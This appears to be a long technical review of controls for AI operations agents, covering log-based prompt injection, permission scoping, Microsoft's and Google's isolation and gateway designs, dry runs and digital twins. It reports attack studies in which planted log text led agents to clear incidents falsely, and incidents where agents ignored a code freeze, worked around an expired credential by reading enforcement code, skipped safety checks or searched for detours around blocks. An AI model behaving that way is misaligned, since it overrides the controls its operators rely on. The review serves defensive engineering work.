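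*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a more thorough change. Applications would report events as typed records, for example that a deployment went from "ready" to "degraded", and would store free text separately. In 50 attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, planted text made the agent falsely clear an incident 78% of the time with plain logs and 62% with structured logs, but never with the new format. In 48 of the 50 trials with the new format, the agent didn't open the free text. With no successes in 50 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Companies would also need to change how their applications produce telemetry, while AIOpsShield works with existing ones.

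### Poisoned security logs can hide an attack

An attacker may want an agent to do nothing. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this with synthetic security logs and one small model, GPT-4o mini. The model labelled log entries as benign or malicious, summarised them or recommended a response. It had no tools, so the results concern recommendations, not executed actions.

Each condition used 120 log entries that recorded an attack and had planted text added. Plain orders to ignore instructions never got an attack labelled benign. Text written to look like a note from a security administrator worked much better, as did text that imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict. The table shows how often each type succeeded.

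| Defence | Attack labelled benign (false administrator's note) | Attack left out or played down in the summary (false verdict) | No action recommended (false administrator's note) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 34% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 15% | 75% | 11% |
| Fields marked, suspicious words removed | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| Fields marked, only fixed answers allowed | 33% | 38% | 20% |

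No defence was best for all three tasks. Marking fields as untrusted worked well for labels but left most summaries wrong. Pandey and Bhujang also report that the average success rate of attacks fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. That average includes two types of attack that almost never worked, so it understates the risk from an attacker who chooses a more effective type.

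Bad summaries matter for operations agents because one agent often investigates and passes its conclusions to another. In the Sentry attack, the product's assistant read the false report and repeated the planted fix as its own conclusion, which the coding agent then trusted.

### Confirming a claim before a write

Before making any change, an agent should confirm an explanation it finds in a log against a source that outsiders can't write to. In the trials by Pasquini and colleagues, nothing was broken, and the errors came from requests for pages and users that didn't exist. If the agent had requested a few ordinary pages, they would probably have loaded, and the agent could have recognized the errors as harmless. It could also have checked the control plane's record of recent changes and the running service's configuration, which this attacker couldn't alter.

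The check has to test the claimed cause. The false report described above gave the web server's correct version number, but that didn't show that the version had caused any errors. A second log entry may not confirm the cause either, because one request can leave text in several places. A second model that reads the same log adds no independent evidence.

The proposed repair needs a separate check from the diagnosis. Even if a server really is out of date, the agent should get the download location for the replacement from the company's own procedures or its list of approved software rather than from a log entry.

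Software outside the model should enforce limits on the agent's actions, since planted text may already have misled the model. The design by He and Yu doesn't let summaries or other derived conclusions authorise a repair. Shah suggests allowing reads automatically, holding ordinary writes for a person's approval, and blocking permission changes and shell commands. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) requires at least one main control outside the agent for every threat, including a planted log line with an instruction to shut down a checkout service. The paper analyses such scenarios but doesn't test them. Narrow credentials and network limits reduce the harm if a false claim still gets past the other controls. A person's approval helps only if it covers the exact command.

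None of these studies measures how many attacks independent confirmation would stop, or how much it would slow repairs. Confirmation need not delay diagnosis, because an agent can keep reading and testing explanations while only the write is on hold.

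## How do permissions and outside controls limit a wrong action?

An operator can instruct an agent not to delete a database, which makes a deletion less likely. The operator can also give the agent a login without permission to delete the database, so any attempt fails. Google and Microsoft use both methods, but they rely on the controls outside the agent.

### Why an instruction can't guarantee behaviour

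An instruction is one of many pieces of text that influence a model's next action, and the model can break it unless other software enforces it. The code freeze at Replit failed because no other software enforced it.

An instruction may disappear during a long run, when the software around the model replaces older text with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. It also cites a study of instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software, so those rules worked only if the model followed them.

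Turning every written rule into a hard control is difficult. *ActPlane* (2026) examined instruction files from 64 popular software projects, classed 64% of the statements as policies and found that 74% depended on context that nobody could define in advance. For example, a rule against restarting a database during a backup works only if the software enforcing it can detect when a backup is running.

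Rules based only on a command's text can't distinguish ordinary debugging from theft when an agent reads a stored password. In *AgentTrust* (2026), a hand-written set of rules for cloud and Kubernetes commands raised accuracy on unseen cases only from 48% to 56%. The paper promotes an alternative to fixed rules, so this isn't a neutral test, but the result fits the earlier point that the same command can be routine or catastrophic.

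A control also has to run somewhere the agent can't access. At first, Microsoft ran the model's code on the same machine that held the agent's credentials and the software that enforced its policy. When a GitHub token expired, the agent read the enforcement software's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. A stricter check on the same machine wouldn't have solved the problem, because the agent could have read, changed or stopped it.

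### Access that fits the task

The oldest outside control is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. Companies usually settle for giving people access by role, because nobody has time to reset an engineer's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work.

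Limiting permissions in advance is harder for an agent on call, because nobody can tell from an alert about slow checkouts which of several dozen services will need a change. The agent could start with read access and request permission to change one resource after it has a diagnosis, but a person or another system must then judge that request.

Companies also often grant software more permissions than it needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) analysed 789 serverless applications (programs that a cloud provider runs on demand) and found excess permissions in 47.7% of them. In 18.8%, the unneeded permissions could have helped an intruder gain further access. These applications weren't agents, but agents get their cloud permissions through the same systems.

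Even a carefully chosen role can be too coarse. In Kubernetes, a role specifies which operations an agent may perform on which types of object, and in which namespace. A role that lets an agent change the number of copies of a program can't stop the agent from setting that number to zero, which would shut the program down. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends an admission policy for such cases, which is a rule about the content of a request that the Kubernetes API server checks before accepting a write. The rule applies even if the agent bypasses its other controls and contacts the server directly with a stolen token.

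### Microsoft's isolated machine

Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent in two parts. A trusted environment runs the model's reasoning loop and holds the policies. The tools and any code the model writes run in each agent's own microVM, a small virtual machine. Inside it, the agent may install packages, start programs and edit files. The agent can't reach the software that assigns its tools and permissions, because that software uses a separate file system.

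Microsoft chose lightweight virtual machines (microVMs) over containers because containers on the same host share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Each microVM has its own kernel, so a program that compromises that kernel must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

The network around the microVM blocks outbound traffic by default, except to approved destinations. The agent may still try to upload a screenshot to an unvetted text-recognition service, as it did in one case, but the network blocks the request.

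Approved destinations remain a risk if the agent holds a password or token. An agent that works with code has to reach GitHub, and a program that stole its token could use the token on GitHub too. Microsoft therefore keeps real credentials out of the microVM. Suppose the agent has corrected a Terraform file and wants to upload the change with `git push`:

1. Git asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a string that is worthless by itself.
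2. Git sends its request with the handle to a proxy at the edge of the microVM.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, that the request is going to the approved repository, that pushing to this branch is the approved operation and that nobody has used the handle before.
4. If all four checks pass, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

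The real credential never appears in the microVM's files, in the model's context or in its memory. Existing tools such as `git`, `az` and `kubectl` need no changes because they request credentials as before.

The proxy doesn't protect secrets that arrive as data. A log or a customer's repository may contain a password, and an `az` command may return a key as its normal output. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets before the model reads them, but it misses any it doesn't recognise.

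### The asking user's role as a cap

A team usually shares one operations agent, which creates a risk that programmers call the confused deputy. If the agent has administrator access, a junior employee could use it to make a change they aren't allowed to make directly.

Microsoft limits what the agent can do by applying the user's role before the model starts reasoning. Readers can only observe the agent. Users can chat with it but can't alter settings that affect others. Operators can manage those shared settings, and administrators can also approve high-privilege actions. The role determines which tools the agent has in that session, which resources it can reach and which credentials the proxy will supply. The agent can perform only actions that the user may perform and the environment allows.

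The role also limits which memories the agent can read or write. Otherwise, a junior employee could teach the agent a bad procedure that it would later follow in an administrator's session.

A user's role can limit the agent's access only when a user makes the request. When an alert starts the agent, only the environment and the approval rules limit what it can do.

### The gaps Microsoft admits

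Microsoft describes two gaps that it recently closed. In one, the agent could still perform a blocked action through a route that skipped the check. In the other, an outside tool could start doing more after Microsoft had approved it, and the protocol connecting the tool to the agent could not detect the change. Microsoft says it continues to find gaps.

Alternative routes are a general problem. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) ran fixed sets of actions through several arrangements of controls and compared each control's records with what the operating system observed. A gateway checked only the calls that passed through it, so direct network connections bypassed it. The direct connections they tested failed once the researchers also denied outbound traffic by default. This supports Microsoft's use of several boundaries, but the test measured whether a control detected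 an action, not whether its decision was correct.

None of Microsoft's boundaries would reliably have stopped the agent that deallocated a virtual machine after running only three of five safety checks, because deallocating machines was part of its job. Microsoft relies on approval for such cases.

### Draining a cell through Google's gateway

Google's design places more emphasis on whether production can tolerate an action at that moment. Papapanagiotou and colleagues first require every agent to have its own identity, separate from any engineer's. An agent that uses a developer's credentials can do everything the developer can, as reportedly happened with Amazon's Kiro. With separate identities, Google can reserve some actions for people and trace each change to the agent that made it.

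Google's agents have no standing access and get permissions only when they need them. Rate limits cap how fast an agent can act, and circuit breakers cut it off if it gets stuck in a loop, such as repeatedly restarting the same service. Google doesn't publish the thresholds.

To change production, an agent has to go through a gateway called Actus. Papapanagiotou and colleagues sometimes call this gateway an agent too, but they describe its safety boundaries as deterministic, so the same request in the same conditions should get the same answer. Suppose AI Operator, Google's incident agent, sees errors from one cell and wants to drain its traffic:

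1. AI Operator chooses "drain" from a list of available mitigations and submits a request. It can't run a script on the load balancer itself.
2. Actus fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. Actus confirms that the request concerns an open incident and looks for other actions already under way.
4. The gateway verifies that the remaining cells have enough capacity, applies limits that cover all callers and performs a dry run.
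5. If the risk is high or production looks abnormal, Actus holds the plan for an engineer, even if the agent normally has permission to act alone. Otherwise, it carries out the drain.
6. Actus keeps checking the infrastructure until it knows whether the drain succeeded.

In an idealised case, the capacity check is simple arithmetic. Suppose a service has three cells that can each handle 1,000 requests a second. At a quiet hour, each receives 600, or 1,800 in total. Draining one would send 900 to each of the other two, so the drain is safe. At a peak of 800 per cell, the same drain would send 1,200 to each and overload both.

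The check for concurrent actions matters because two drains that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. If two agents each drain a different cell at the quiet hour, all 1,800 requests go to the last one. With *n* equal cells of capacity *C* and total traffic *T*, draining *k* of them is safe only if *T* ≤ (*n* − *k*)*C*. An agent that doesn't know about the other drain will use *k* = 1 instead of *k* = 2.

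These gateway checks can prevent an overload, but they can't establish that the drain will help. If AI Operator identifies the wrong cell as faulty, the plan still passes because the incident is open and the other cells have room. The drain then wastes time, leaving a healthy cell idle while users keep seeing errors.

Google's engineers also have a "red button" for large or confusing outages. They can use it to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw permission to act without approval across the whole company. Pausing a traffic drain halfway doesn't move the traffic back, so an engineer may still have to finish or reverse the drain.

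Such gateways predate language models. Schulman and Perot (2018) presented a service that programs needed approval from before touching production. One rule blocked any change that could affect Google Web Search if the engineer on call for it had recently been paged. Another stopped approving network switch upgrades after recent upgrades had broken some switches. The service had its own red button, because a misconfigured safety service can also cause trouble.

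### A test with four permitted actions

Google and Microsoft describe their designs but don't publish controlled tests of them. Neither company reports how many harmful actions its controls stopped, how many they missed or how many useful repairs they delayed. The public measurements come from much smaller systems.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) tested a gateway on a four-machine Kubernetes cluster. The model reads a summary of the evidence and returns one action in a fixed format. It can add one copy of a program, raise the program's processor allowance by a tenth of a core, evict one pod or roll back a release. Ordinary code, the only part of the system that can make changes, then checks the action against these limits, the company's list of protected targets and the current state of the cluster.

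The researchers ran 78 recorded model outputs through the checks, which allowed 77 and rejected one that asked for three extra copies. The checks also rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs, such as requests to delete a namespace or add 99 copies. In a live test, Claude Sonnet chose the right service to repair in all five runs, although the visible slowdown was in a different service. Each plan needed approval, but the test program automatically approved any that passed the checks.

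Habibi and Leon-Garcia showed that the code enforces its list of permitted actions, at least on 89 inputs, but a permitted action can still be the wrong one. In one constructed case, a program was slow because a neighbour on the same machine was using up the processor. ARBITER's fixed rules called for raising the program's processor allowance, which is within the cap but leaves the neighbour in place. All three models tested chose to evict a pod instead, which was the better repair. The cap would have limited the harm from the fixed rules' mistake, but users would have waited longer for a solution.

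### ANI-Gamut: better results, same damage

Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, asked whether the interface given to an agent affects how often it succeeds and how often it breaks something else. Their pilot, from September 2026, used an emulated network of about 25 nodes that already carried many customers' services. The model, the prompt and the limit on steps stayed the same, and only the interface changed:

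- **Raw shell:** the agent can type any command.
- **Limited command line:** the agent can use only configuration commands and can restore an earlier snapshot of a device.
- **Limited command line with blocklist:** the software also refuses certain destructive commands.
- **Service request:** the agent fills in fixed fields that describe the connection it wants. Software then changes all the devices together, tests the result and reverses the changes if the test fails.

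The two tasks were to add a new service and to change a customer's live network of 25 sites by adding two sites, moving two and removing one. The table shows successful runs.

| Task | Raw shell | Limited command line | With blocklist | Service request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a service | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 11 of 20 | Not reported |
| Add a service during network faults | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
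| Change a live network | 0 of 6 | Not reported | Not reported | 6 of 6 |

The service request did far better than the raw shell. On the live network, the agent with a raw shell built about 85% of the required connections every time but never finished within its 40 steps. With the service request, it needed three steps and about a ninth as many tokens. If the two interfaces were equally good, there would be only about a 3% chance, or 2 × (½)⁶, that the same one would do better in all six comparisons. The differences among the three command-line versions could easily be due to chance.

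No run damaged another customer's service, whichever interface the agent used, so the blocklist had no damage to prevent. ANI-Gamut attributes the lack of damage partly to the agents, which gave up when they got stuck, and partly to the network. Each customer had separate routing tables, so a mistake in one customer's configuration couldn't spread to another's.

This explanation is plausible, but the pilot didn't test it. Every run used the isolated network, so the results can't show how much damage isolation prevented. They also can't show that the interface has no effect on damage where customers share more infrastructure. Bracciale and colleagues suggest testing a shared firewall next, where one careless reset could affect every customer.

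The samples are also too small to show that damage is rare. By the 3/*n* rule, the results across all 88 runs are still consistent with a true damage rate of about 3.4%. The researchers' target for production is about one damaging run in 100,000, which would take roughly 300,000 harmless runs to demonstrate.

Unlike the shell, the service request had fixed fields, automatic reversal, carefully engineered software behind it and a control channel that the injected faults didn't disrupt. The pilot's results don't show how much each difference contributed to the improvement. This matters little to an operator choosing between complete products, but adding fixed fields alone to an existing tool may not bring the same improvement.

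### Do tight limits make agents useless?

An agent can't repair a service it can't reach, so any restriction may prevent some repairs. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this effect for 12 combinations of coding agent and model on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, the agents had no administrator rights, could write only to certain folders and could contact only approved internet addresses. This policy reduced the share of tasks solved by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the combination, and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%.

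Seven of the tasks were impossible under that policy. Without them, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. Most of the remaining loss came from 32 tasks that needed a detour because their standard solution no longer worked. Average success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%.

Before deploying an agent, an operations team could run its known repair procedures under the proposed limits and see which ones fail. Davidovich and colleagues studied coding tasks and didn't measure whether the limits improved security, so their percentages don't apply directly to operations. But the agents' reaction to a blocked step is still relevant. They seldom stopped early and often spent their time looking for a way around it. During an outage, an agent should instead quickly report a blocked repair to an engineer.

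In ANI-Gamut, by contrast, the agent succeeded most often with the most restrictive interface. That interface, the service request, gave the agent a tested way to do its job, whereas the strict policy in *Permission Denied* only removed options. But nobody can foresee every repair, so purpose-built actions won't cover them all. AWS's agent, for example, couldn't restore the missing firewall rule.

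Microsoft accepts that restriction is "only half the answer". If a person has to approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system. Microsoft argues that strong outside limits allow more autonomy because they cap the harm from a mistake, so fewer actions need a person's approval. For example, the agent can write and run any code inside its microVM without approval.

The argument is convincing for code that runs in isolation, where a mistake can damage only a disposable machine, but weaker for production changes, which must take effect outside the microVM. Microsoft still requires approval for every such change and blocks all deletions. It is building a separate guard that would allow low-risk changes without approval, and calls this guard the least settled part of its design.

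## What does a dry run catch, and what does it miss?

An agent with the right permissions can still delete or restart the wrong thing. An operator can reduce that risk by checking what an action would do before the agent takes it. In a dry run, a tool reports the changes it would make without making them. Engineers can also rehearse a change in other ways, which differ in how much of the real action they carry out.

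### Four kinds of rehearsal

A schema check tests an infrastructure file without carrying out any of the change it describes. The command `terraform validate`, for example, compares the file with the provider's schema, which defines the available resource types and settings. This catches misspelt or missing settings. The command doesn't look at the customer's cloud, so it accepts a file that refers to a deleted network.

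The `terraform plan` command compares the configuration file with the current state of the resources Terraform manages and lists those it would create, change or destroy. Kubernetes has a similar feature for single requests, the server-side dry run. *KEP-576* (2018), which proposed the feature, set the goal of showing whether a request would succeed and what it would do. The server fills in default values, validates the object, applies the admission policies and returns the result without storing it (Kubernetes, 2019).

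During a dry run, the server stores nothing, so Kubernetes starts no pods and downloads no images. A deployment with a bad image tag, one of the faults in SRE-Marathon, would therefore normally pass the dry run and fail when applied.

*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) tested Terraform files written by a model on LocalStack, an emulator that imitates most AWS services on an ordinary computer. The benchmark it started from contacted AWS itself, with a constant risk of creating real resources by accident. LocalStack removed that risk, along with the restrictions that differ from one AWS account to another. Removing those restrictions makes tests repeatable but hides one reason why real deployments fail.

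The most complete rehearsal is a real deployment in a separate test account, where the provider creates the machines and applies its rules. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, did this in an AWS account with default limits and no existing resources, and deleted everything after each test. Using an empty account stops tests from interfering with each other, but it also means they can't catch conflicts with resources that already exist in a production account.

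The dry run must also be harmless. The agent that emptied a personal website's live database was running a Prisma command for comparing two versions of the database's structure. Kubernetes reduces this risk by processing a dry run only if every admission controller (a program that checks or modifies requests) involved is declared to have no side effects during dry runs.

### Changing a machine from standard to spot

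An agent might try to save money by changing an Azure virtual machine from standard to spot in a Terraform file. Yang and colleagues point out that users may wrongly expect the machine to keep running during the change, and propose that agents warn users about such side effects before acting.

The schema check passes, because "spot" is a valid setting. The plan then shows that Terraform will destroy and recreate the machine. Anyone who reads the plan can stop the change.

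The plan still leaves out much of what determines whether the change is safe. It lists machines and disks, but not the files on them, so a disk with the only copy of customers' uploads looks the same as an empty one.

A dry run also doesn't check whether Azure will have a spot machine of the right size available when Terraform requests one. Terraform normally destroys the old machine before it creates the replacement, so if none is available, the service could end up with no machine. Terraform also has no built-in rollback, as Zhang and colleagues note, and a failed deployment can leave resources half-created.

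A plan covers only the resources in one Terraform project. If another team's payment service calls this machine, that service won't appear in the plan. The plan also doesn't show whether the application can keep working when Azure later takes the spot machine back.

Finally, somebody may change the infrastructure after Terraform makes the plan. HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, warns that such changes can alter the plan's effect and advises engineers to check the final plan again before applying it. Terraform can save a plan, and HashiCorp guarantees that the changes it later applies match the ones people approved, even on a different machine. But the approved changes may no longer be safe. If an engineer approved replacing a resource because its data was backed up, and somebody has since deleted the backup, applying the saved plan destroys the only copy of the data.

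The table compares what each kind of rehearsal would reveal about this change. LocalStack imitates AWS, so the third row assumes a similar emulator for Azure. The entries follow from how each method works, not from an experiment.

| Rehearsal | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | "Spot" is a valid setting | The machine will be destroyed |
| Plan | Terraform will destroy and recreate the machine | Files on the disk, spare capacity, services outside the project |
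| Emulator | Whether the agent's steps work in the right order | Azure's real capacity and the account's limits |
| Test account | Whether Azure can really make the change, and how long it takes | Production data and traffic, capacity on another day |

### Where generated infrastructure code fails

Most measurements of these checks come from studies in which a model writes an infrastructure file from a description. Zhang and colleagues gave six models 153 such tasks in CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform. They put each file through a format check, a schema check and a real deployment. Of the files that passed both checks, 42.7% failed to deploy.

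Such a file might name a machine image that AWS has withdrawn, or a service that isn't available in the chosen region. But the most common error was a parameter without a value. A plan would probably have caught many of these missing values, but Zhang and colleagues deployed straight after the schema check. The 42.7% is therefore the failure rate after a schema check alone, and it would be lower after a plan.

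In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) ran `terraform validate` and `terraform plan` on files from seven models. GPT-5.4 did best on `validate`, with 85.3% of its files passing, but only 73.1% of those also passed `plan`. For Claude Opus, 80.4% of files passed `validate`, and 88.5% of those passed `plan`. Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 failed plans stopped because a variable had no value. An engineer could supply most of these values in a minute, so a plan often fails because the file is unfinished rather than dangerous.

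Nekrasov and colleagues classified the errors that GPT-4o made on 458 Terraform tasks. Of the 774 technical errors, 94.5% violated the provider's schema, 1.5% violated Terraform's basic syntax and 4.0% were runtime errors, such as a reference to a missing file. Most of the unsupported settings had never existed in any version of the AWS schema, so the model had made them up rather than taken them from an old version.

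Runtime problems are more common than these shares suggest, because a file with a schema error usually fails before any other errors appear, and LocalStack doesn't reproduce the limits of a real account.

*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic job, editing an existing project. The projects use AWS's Cloud Development Kit, in which a Python program generates the CloudFormation file. Tests inspect that file without deploying it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, completing 34 of the 100 tasks on the first attempt. Depending on the model, syntax errors such as misused settings made up 40% to 85% of failures, and logical errors 5% to 30%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

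The checks that take the least effort to run catch most of the mistakes. But the dangerous mistakes are in files that pass these checks, because a schema error blocks the deployment and leaves the cloud unchanged.

### A valid file can describe the wrong system

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested the files generated for 186 tasks with `terraform validate`, `terraform plan` and written rules about what each task required. The table shows where the files failed. In the last three rows, GPT-4o had increasing help. It could look up documentation in the first, also retry up to three times using the error messages in the second, and also read the rules in the third.

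| Model | Failed schema check | Failed plan | Broke the task's rules | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 |
| GPT-4o with documentation | 27 | 19 | 9 | 131 |
| GPT-4o with documentation and retries | 8 | 7 | 14 | 157 |
| GPT-4o with documentation, retries and the rules | 1 | 9 | 3 | 173 |

GPT-5.4 broke the rules on more tasks than GPT-4o because more of its files reached the last check. Jouini calls this "failure promotion". Both models failed on about 19% of the files that reached that check. GPT-5.4 was much better at writing valid Terraform, but its valid files were no more likely to contain what the task required. This comparison may slightly understate GPT-5.4's performance, since the extra files that got through may have been for harder tasks.

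Nekrasov and colleagues found the same gap in GPT-4o's output, where 46 of 170 technically valid files (27%) didn't match the request. When they supplied the relevant documentation, the share of technically valid files rose from 37% to 83%, but about a quarter of the valid files still didn't match. In Jouini's tests, by contrast, documentation reduced the failure rate at the last check to 6%. The two studies supplied documentation differently and used different versions of the rules, so it isn't clear how far documentation closes this gap.

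One of Nekrasov's tasks called for a serverless cluster of MSK, AWS's message-streaming service, but the model wrote a file for an ordinary cluster. Both are real AWS products, so neither a schema check nor a plan would flag the error. A reader would have to compare the plan with the original request to catch it.

Real deployment doesn't solve this problem either. Zhang and colleagues checked the final files for 51 tasks against an expert's list of requirements, and only 25.2% had all the required resources and settings. Only 8.4% of the deployable files to which a security scanner's rules applied passed every rule, although the average file passed about three quarters of them. Vargas and colleagues found that even with detailed security instructions, only 23.1% of Claude Opus's valid files passed every check in one scanner, while 92.5% passed another. A file that passes one scanner may therefore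 break rules that only the other includes.

### Error messages help with the errors they describe

An agent can use the errors from a failed dry run to correct its work. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an average of 24.6% of files deployed successfully on the first attempt. The researchers then returned the errors to the model, at first naming only the stage that had failed and later giving the full message. After up to 15 attempts, about 75% deployed, and Claude 3.5 reached 95.5%. The full messages accounted for most of the improvement.

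All six models exceeded 90% within 25 attempts when a cloud engineer also gave advice. That engineer could see a correct solution, so this result doesn't show what an agent could do alone.

When Tarasova and colleagues allowed one retry, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 34% to 44% with brief error messages and to 64% with detailed ones. They acknowledge that the improvement may look too large because the detailed messages sometimes contained the exact value the test expected, which the model could copy without understanding the problem. Cloud providers' error messages are rarely as helpful as the detailed ones in this test.

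Retries also can't fix a mistake that produces no error message, such as when an agent asks for the wrong kind of cluster and the provider creates it. In Jouini's last experiment, showing GPT-4o the rules reduced the number of files that broke them from 14 to three. A company can likewise show an agent the rules it has written down, such as a ban on public storage, but not requirements that nobody has thought to state.

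### Failed deployments are not prevented damage

These studies measure whether a model can write a file that deploys and, in some cases, whether the file is secure and matches the request. None of them counts damaging actions that a dry run prevented. Most of their tasks create something new, so there is nothing to destroy, and a failed deployment is usually safe.

Bell, who works for the infrastructure software company Pulumi, recommends dry runs but warns that they miss problems with permissions, network connections and existing resources. Bell also argues that pass rates can encourage the wrong behaviour. The talk *When AI Agents Meet Production Infrastructure* gives the example of an agent that has to remove a file of secrets from a project's history. A typical benchmark records a failure whether the agent says it isn't confident and does nothing or destroys the whole project. The example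 doesn't come from a study, but the criticism applies to most of the scores above.

Google nevertheless requires any system or interface meant for agents to support a dry-run mode, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. The agent, the safety software and human reviewers should be able to predict the outcome and the blast radius before anything in production changes.

This rule fills a gap, because Terraform's plan doesn't cover delete requests that an agent sends directly to the cloud provider. But predicting the blast radius takes more than listing the affected resources. For a traffic drain, for example, it also involves checking capacity. Google doesn't report how accurate its predictions are.

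There is no count of the damage dry runs have prevented, so past accidents are the best available guide. At PocketOS, a dry run that listed the production database and its backups would have given the agent, or a person, a clear reason to stop. At DataTalks.Club, Terraform could list everything it was about to destroy, but nobody read the list. For Microsoft's agent, a dry run would have shown that the virtual machine was about to stop, which the agent intended, but it wouldn't have replaced the safety checks the agent skipped.

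A dry run helps most when an agent incorrectly predicts what its action will do, and much less when the prediction is correct but the intended effect is itself a mistake.

### Explore in a sandbox, then run a fixed program

Yang and colleagues propose splitting each task into two phases and using rehearsal to change how an agent works, instead of only to check its last step. Agents learn by trying things and reading the errors, which is slow, expensive and risky in production.

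In the first phase, the agent experiments freely in a sandbox. If it has to update all of a company's network gateways, for example, it creates a new gateway in a test subscription and tries several ways of updating it. It then turns the method that worked into a program, which Yang and colleagues call a "metaprogram". Other software can test this program and check it for errors and violations of company policy. In the second phase, the agent runs the checked program in production.

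For the change from standard to spot, the program might have these steps:

1. Save an image of the old machine and confirm that the image is complete.
2. Create a spot machine from the image, and stop if Azure has no capacity.
3. Check that the application works on the new machine.
4. Move users to the new machine, and only then delete the old one.

Most of Yang and colleagues' prototypes failed at the first step, and in a sandbox such a failure would mean losing a test machine at most. With this order, the old machine also keeps running if spot capacity is short.

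A rehearsal in the sandbox could still miss a serious mistake. Users may upload files to the old machine after the agent saves an image of it, and those files won't be on the new one. Nobody uploads files to a test machine, so every rehearsal would succeed. Somebody has to realize that the program needs a step that pauses uploads or copies the later files.

A fixed program, like an ordinary script, can't skip a safety check that it must pass before continuing. But Yang and colleagues also want the agent to adapt to load spikes, outages and price changes while it works in production. If the agent rewrites the program to adapt, it is no longer running the version that passed the checks. The program could instead include alternatives for expected situations and stop for an engineer in all others.

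Yang and colleagues haven't built or tested this design. It seems best suited to planned work such as upgrades, which can wait an hour for a sandbox test. During an outage, setting up a realistic test environment could take longer than the repair.

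## Can a digital twin show what an action will do?

A dry run lists what a change would touch, but doesn't show how the service will behave over the following minutes. Before Google's gateway drains a cell, it can calculate whether the remaining cells have room. It is harder to work out whether queues will build up while the traffic moves, or what users' programs will do when some of their requests fail. To find out in advance, engineers can try the action on a digital twin, a model or replica that software keeps synchronized with the real system.

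Digital twins come from manufacturing and aviation. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes them as exchanging data with the physical system to stay synchronised. A staging copy doesn't do this. It runs the same software with its own data and light traffic, and it may be weeks out of date without causing trouble, whereas a twin may give the wrong answer when it is ten minutes out of date.

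### Copy, act, run forward, compare

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe the procedure for industrial plants. In a cloud it would look the same:

1. Software copies the live system's current state into the twin.
2. It applies the agent's proposed action to the twin only.
3. It runs the twin forward, for example through the next 30 minutes.
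4. It compares the result with limits that engineers have set, such as the longest acceptable time in an unsafe state.
5. If the result is within the limits, it releases the action to the live system. Otherwise, it tells the agent why the action failed, and the agent tries again.

A useful rejection states what the limit is, which component exceeded it and by how much. According to the tutorial, an agent then finds an acceptable action much faster than after a plain refusal. After a fixed number of attempts, the ordinary safety procedures take over.

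Fixed rules take much less computation to run, but they can't predict behaviour over time. A rule can check whether a temperature setting is within its permitted range, but not whether the cooling system can reach that temperature.

### Testing recovery commands on a replica

*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, August 2026) describes an agent that tries its commands on a digital twin before using them to recover servers after a cyberattack. Gao, Li and Hammar explain that a cloud customer could build this twin by taking snapshots of the affected machines and starting them in a private cloud. Their own test version uses containers to run five servers, a gateway that detects intrusions and a machine that launches the attacks.

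In simulation mode, one of its two modes, the twin uses a simplified model. This model is a graph of which servers an attacker could reach from which others, with a probability for each step. The system estimates these probabilities by repeatedly trying the suspected attack methods on the replica. It then simulates different recovery orders to decide which server to recover first. A compromised server that connects two parts of the network usually comes early, because the attack can spread through it.

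In emulation mode, the system runs real commands on the replica. A language model proposes several commands and the steps that might follow each one. The planner rules out any sequence with a command that fails on the replica, and chooses the one that would finish the recovery soonest.

The three test attacks compromised three, four and five servers through weaknesses such as guessable passwords. In 50 runs of each attack, the system fully recovered the network about 90% of the time. Four much larger general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, stayed below 75%, although they received the same recovery order. Two earlier research agents reached 50% to 65%. The more informative comparison of these two is LLM-IR, which also uses a language model to plan several steps ahead but doesn't check its commands on a twin.

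This large difference doesn't show how well the twin matches a real network, because Gao, Li and Hammar ran every test inside the twin. A command that works on the twin but would fail on the real server counts as a success. The reported recovery times also leave out the time for planning and for checking commands on the twin. Each failed check adds to that time, because the system has to generate a new command and reset the twin.

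### OperAItor compares five checks

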